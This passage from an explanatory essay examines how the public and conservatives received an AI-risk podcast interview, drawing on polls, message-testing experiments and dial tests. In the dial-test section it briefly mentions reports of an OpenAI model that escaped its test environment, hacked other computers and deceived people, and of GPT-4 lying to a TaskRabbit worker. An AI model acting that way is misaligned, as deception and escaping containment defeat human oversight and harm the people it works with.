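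These figures describe the show's usual audience, but some episodes attract a different one. The figures also do not show how many people heard the Harrises. By May 2024 the show was on Spotify, YouTube and other services, so no single view count covers everyone, and someone counted as a YouTube viewer may not have stayed for the discussion of licensing.

Comments under the video are even worse evidence. If one viewer in four hundred writes something, the other 399 may think differently. People comment because they are angry, amused or eager to be noticed, and the site shows popular comments first, which encourages others to write more of the same. A researcher could use the comments to find out which parts of the conversation people remembered, but not to estimate the share of listeners who agreed with the brothers.

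Nobody appears to have published a study of whether the interview changed listeners' minds. The effect would be hard to measure. If hearing the interview raised support for a federal AI regulator from 50 to 53 per cent, researchers would need to randomly assign about 4,400 people to hear it and as many not to, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. An ordinary national poll of a thousand people might include a hundred regular Rogan listeners, many of whom would have missed this episode. The margin of error for that group would be about ten points either way.

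A cheaper method is to question the same people before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) did this at Harvard. People who attend such an event have chosen to spend an evening on the subject, as Rogan's listeners choose which episodes to play, so a change in their views may not carry over to other people. Surveying Rogan's listeners before and after the episode would still have been better than guessing at its effect.

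*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tracked internet searches for "AI regulation", an indirect measure of public interest, over a period that includes the interview. Searches stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. The interview therefore did not cause a large rise in public interest in regulation. A small rise might not be visible in the data, because search charts usually show each week relative to the busiest.

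#### Reception on the right

Breitbart, the right-wing news site, had stressed heavy-handed regulation in its March 2024 coverage of the Action Plan, even though the plan contained plenty of material about weapons, spies and China. This suggests that a security argument did not protect the plan from the usual suspicion of new federal powers. But one article is better evidence of what editors thought would interest their readers than of what the readers believed.

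Conservative opinion has since become more varied. In September 2026, *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, a column on Townhall, another conservative site, recommended regulation and security instead of a ban. The Action Plan recommended all three, with the ban applying to the largest training runs. The columnist therefore accepted part of the plan's approach but rejected a ban, which Rogan's listeners never heard was part of the plan.

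### What polls say about his kind of listener

Most Republicans were open to limits on AI before they heard any podcast about it, at least when polled. In July 2024, Time published results from a survey taken within weeks of the interview by the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI. The institute framed the choice much as the brothers did. Three quarters of both Republicans and Democrats preferred a careful approach that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries over a rush to be the first country with extremely powerful AI.

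The wording favoured the cautious answer, since only that option mentioned terrorists. Gallup asked a plainer question in the spring of 2025, in a survey with SCSP, the think tank that had called for an AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project. About 80 per cent of Republicans and independents, and a somewhat higher share of Democrats, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Most people in the survey also wanted America to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many Americans evidently want both, which pollsters can't detect if they ask about only one.

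Even the warning about extinction gets wide agreement. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters in July 2023, 70 per cent agreed with the one-sentence statement that the heads of the labs had signed. According to the Harvard study, only about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same words in 2024. Rogan's audience is more like those voters than like the students, so it was probably not hostile to the brothers.

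Pollsters seldom publish separate results for young men, who make up much of Rogan's audience. In a 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States, optimism about AI was concentrated among men and the better-off. Young men may therefore be somewhat harder to worry about AI than the average Republican or independent, though the survey does not report their views separately.

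The bigger obstacle is that people who favour rules for AI rarely care much about the subject. In the same five-country survey, the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Politicians can safely ignore a view held by 80 per cent of voters when almost none of them vote on it. Rogan may have helped the brothers most by getting millions of people to think about AI for two hours, whatever they concluded.

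### Which warnings persuade people

Trippenbach and colleagues tested whether security is a better subject than extinction for getting people to act on AI. They work for organisations that want the public to press for AI rules. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans short messages and asked which would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. The 18 messages included three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

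Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. On average, a person saw each message a little more than three times. The researchers scored each message by comparing how often people picked it as most compelling and as least compelling, so a message with equal numbers of both would score zero. They weighted the answers to match the country by age, sex, region, education and 2024 vote.

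| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest score |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | People often picked it as least persuasive, but it did best with those aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | One unpopular message lowered the score |
| Existential risk | Lowest overall |

These results partly support the brothers' choice of subject. Warnings about weapons did better than warnings about extinction, and they did best with Republicans, whom most AI campaigners find hard to reach. But the weapons warnings also did best with old people, and Rogan's audience is young. Among those aged 18 to 24, existential risk ranked fourth out of six, higher than in most other groups. The brothers also spent much of the interview on loss of control, which is closer to the theme that scored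 lowest. On this evidence, they would have done better to talk about jobs.

The test is a limited guide to a podcast's effect. It ranked messages against one another, so a message's rank doesn't show how many people it persuaded. Nobody measured opinions before and after, so the test gives no effect size in the usual sense. With only three messages on each theme, one clumsy sentence could lower a whole theme's result, as happened with mental health. Above all, a sentence in an online survey is a poor substitute for two hours of conversation with a host the listener trusts.

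Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did measure changes in opinion, in three larger experiments published in 2025 with 10,800 participants in Britain and the United States. Some participants read news about existential risk, while others read about AI's present harms or its benefits. The stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present problems such as bias and misinformation. This counts against a common complaint about work like the Action Plan, that talk of disaster distracts the public from harm already happening. But Hoes and Gilardi did not test a message about national security, so their results cannot show whether the brothers' framing works better than a plain warning.

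#### What moved conservatives in 2026

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested longer arguments on small groups of conservatives and liberals, with men and women in separate groups. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to show which sentences they liked.

The first-round script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second script replaced those warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked other computers and behaved deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. People who had thought talk of catastrophe was scaremongering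 now saw catastrophe as possible.

Engagious gives no sample sizes and had no control group. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an admission that the subject sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not account for all of the improvement. If the finding is right, it helps explain which parts of the Rogan interview were likely to persuade listeners. "People inside the labs are frightened" is an appeal to authority, much like the one that failed with conservatives. The story of GPT-4 lying to a TaskRabbit worker is an event that listeners can picture, and it may have persuaded more of them even though it was weaker evidence of danger than the brothers suggested.

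The conservatives grudgingly accepted government regulation after hearing about the dangers, but they distrusted bureaucracies and preferred specific measures to the idea of "more regulation". The measures included government testing, mandatory incident reports, a way to switch AI off in a crisis and stricter export controls on chips. Participants in the first round supported these whether or not they believed in future catastrophe. The liberals also had doubts about officials, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" The brothers had asked Rogan's listeners to support an agency, which is probably the least appealing way to describe its work.

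### Does the security argument feed an arms race?

Critics of the national-security framing worry mainly about what it persuades people to do. The brothers argued both that advanced AI is dangerous to everyone and that America's rivals may use it as a weapon. A listener who accepts both claims has a reason to want careful rules, but one who accepts only the second has a reason to want America to build the weapon first. The second claim is also easier to believe, because hostile governments are already familiar.

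*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes this objection about policy in Washington. It argues that once officials treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security, they create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", since any rule can then seem to help China. Its evidence includes what companies told the Trump administration as it prepared its AI strategy. Google described a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy decisions, and Amazon argued that national security was best served by "technological dynamism and open markets". Companies were arguing for fewer rules in the same national-security terms the brothers had used to argue for more.

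There is some evidence of the same pattern in public opinion. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed people in nine countries and found that those who saw more risk in AI were more willing to let armies use it, the reverse of what the researchers expected. One explanation they offer is the security dilemma, in which a country arms itself out of fear, frightens its neighbours into doing the same and ends up no safer. People who think AI is dangerous may want their own side to have it before an enemy does. But the survey shows only that the two opinions are correlated. Some people may call AI risky because they think it is powerful and important, and may support military AI for the same reason.

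In 2025, the brothers' advice shifted to slowing down only China, which is the direction the critics fear. This does not prove that the national-security framing caused the change, but it shows how easily an argument about rivals can lead from restraint to competition, even among people who still worry about losing control of AI.

The reply is that the security argument persuades people whom other arguments do not. Trump's government is the clearest example. TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026) reports that he dismissed the concerns in September 2026, after Dario Amodei had again called for a slowdown and outside audits. Trump said that the only guardrail needed was a president with a "high IQ". Yet in June his administration, which would not act on safety grounds, had used export controls, a national-security power, against Anthropic. The drawback was secrecy, which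 is normal when governments use security powers.

How far the reply holds for ordinary listeners depends on what they want to do about China. Engagious found that conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips, and some of the conservative men feared that American rules would not restrain Beijing. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, though their fear could have led them to demand faster AI development instead. They were therefore more open to a deal with China than the security professionals the brothers consulted for their 2025 report.
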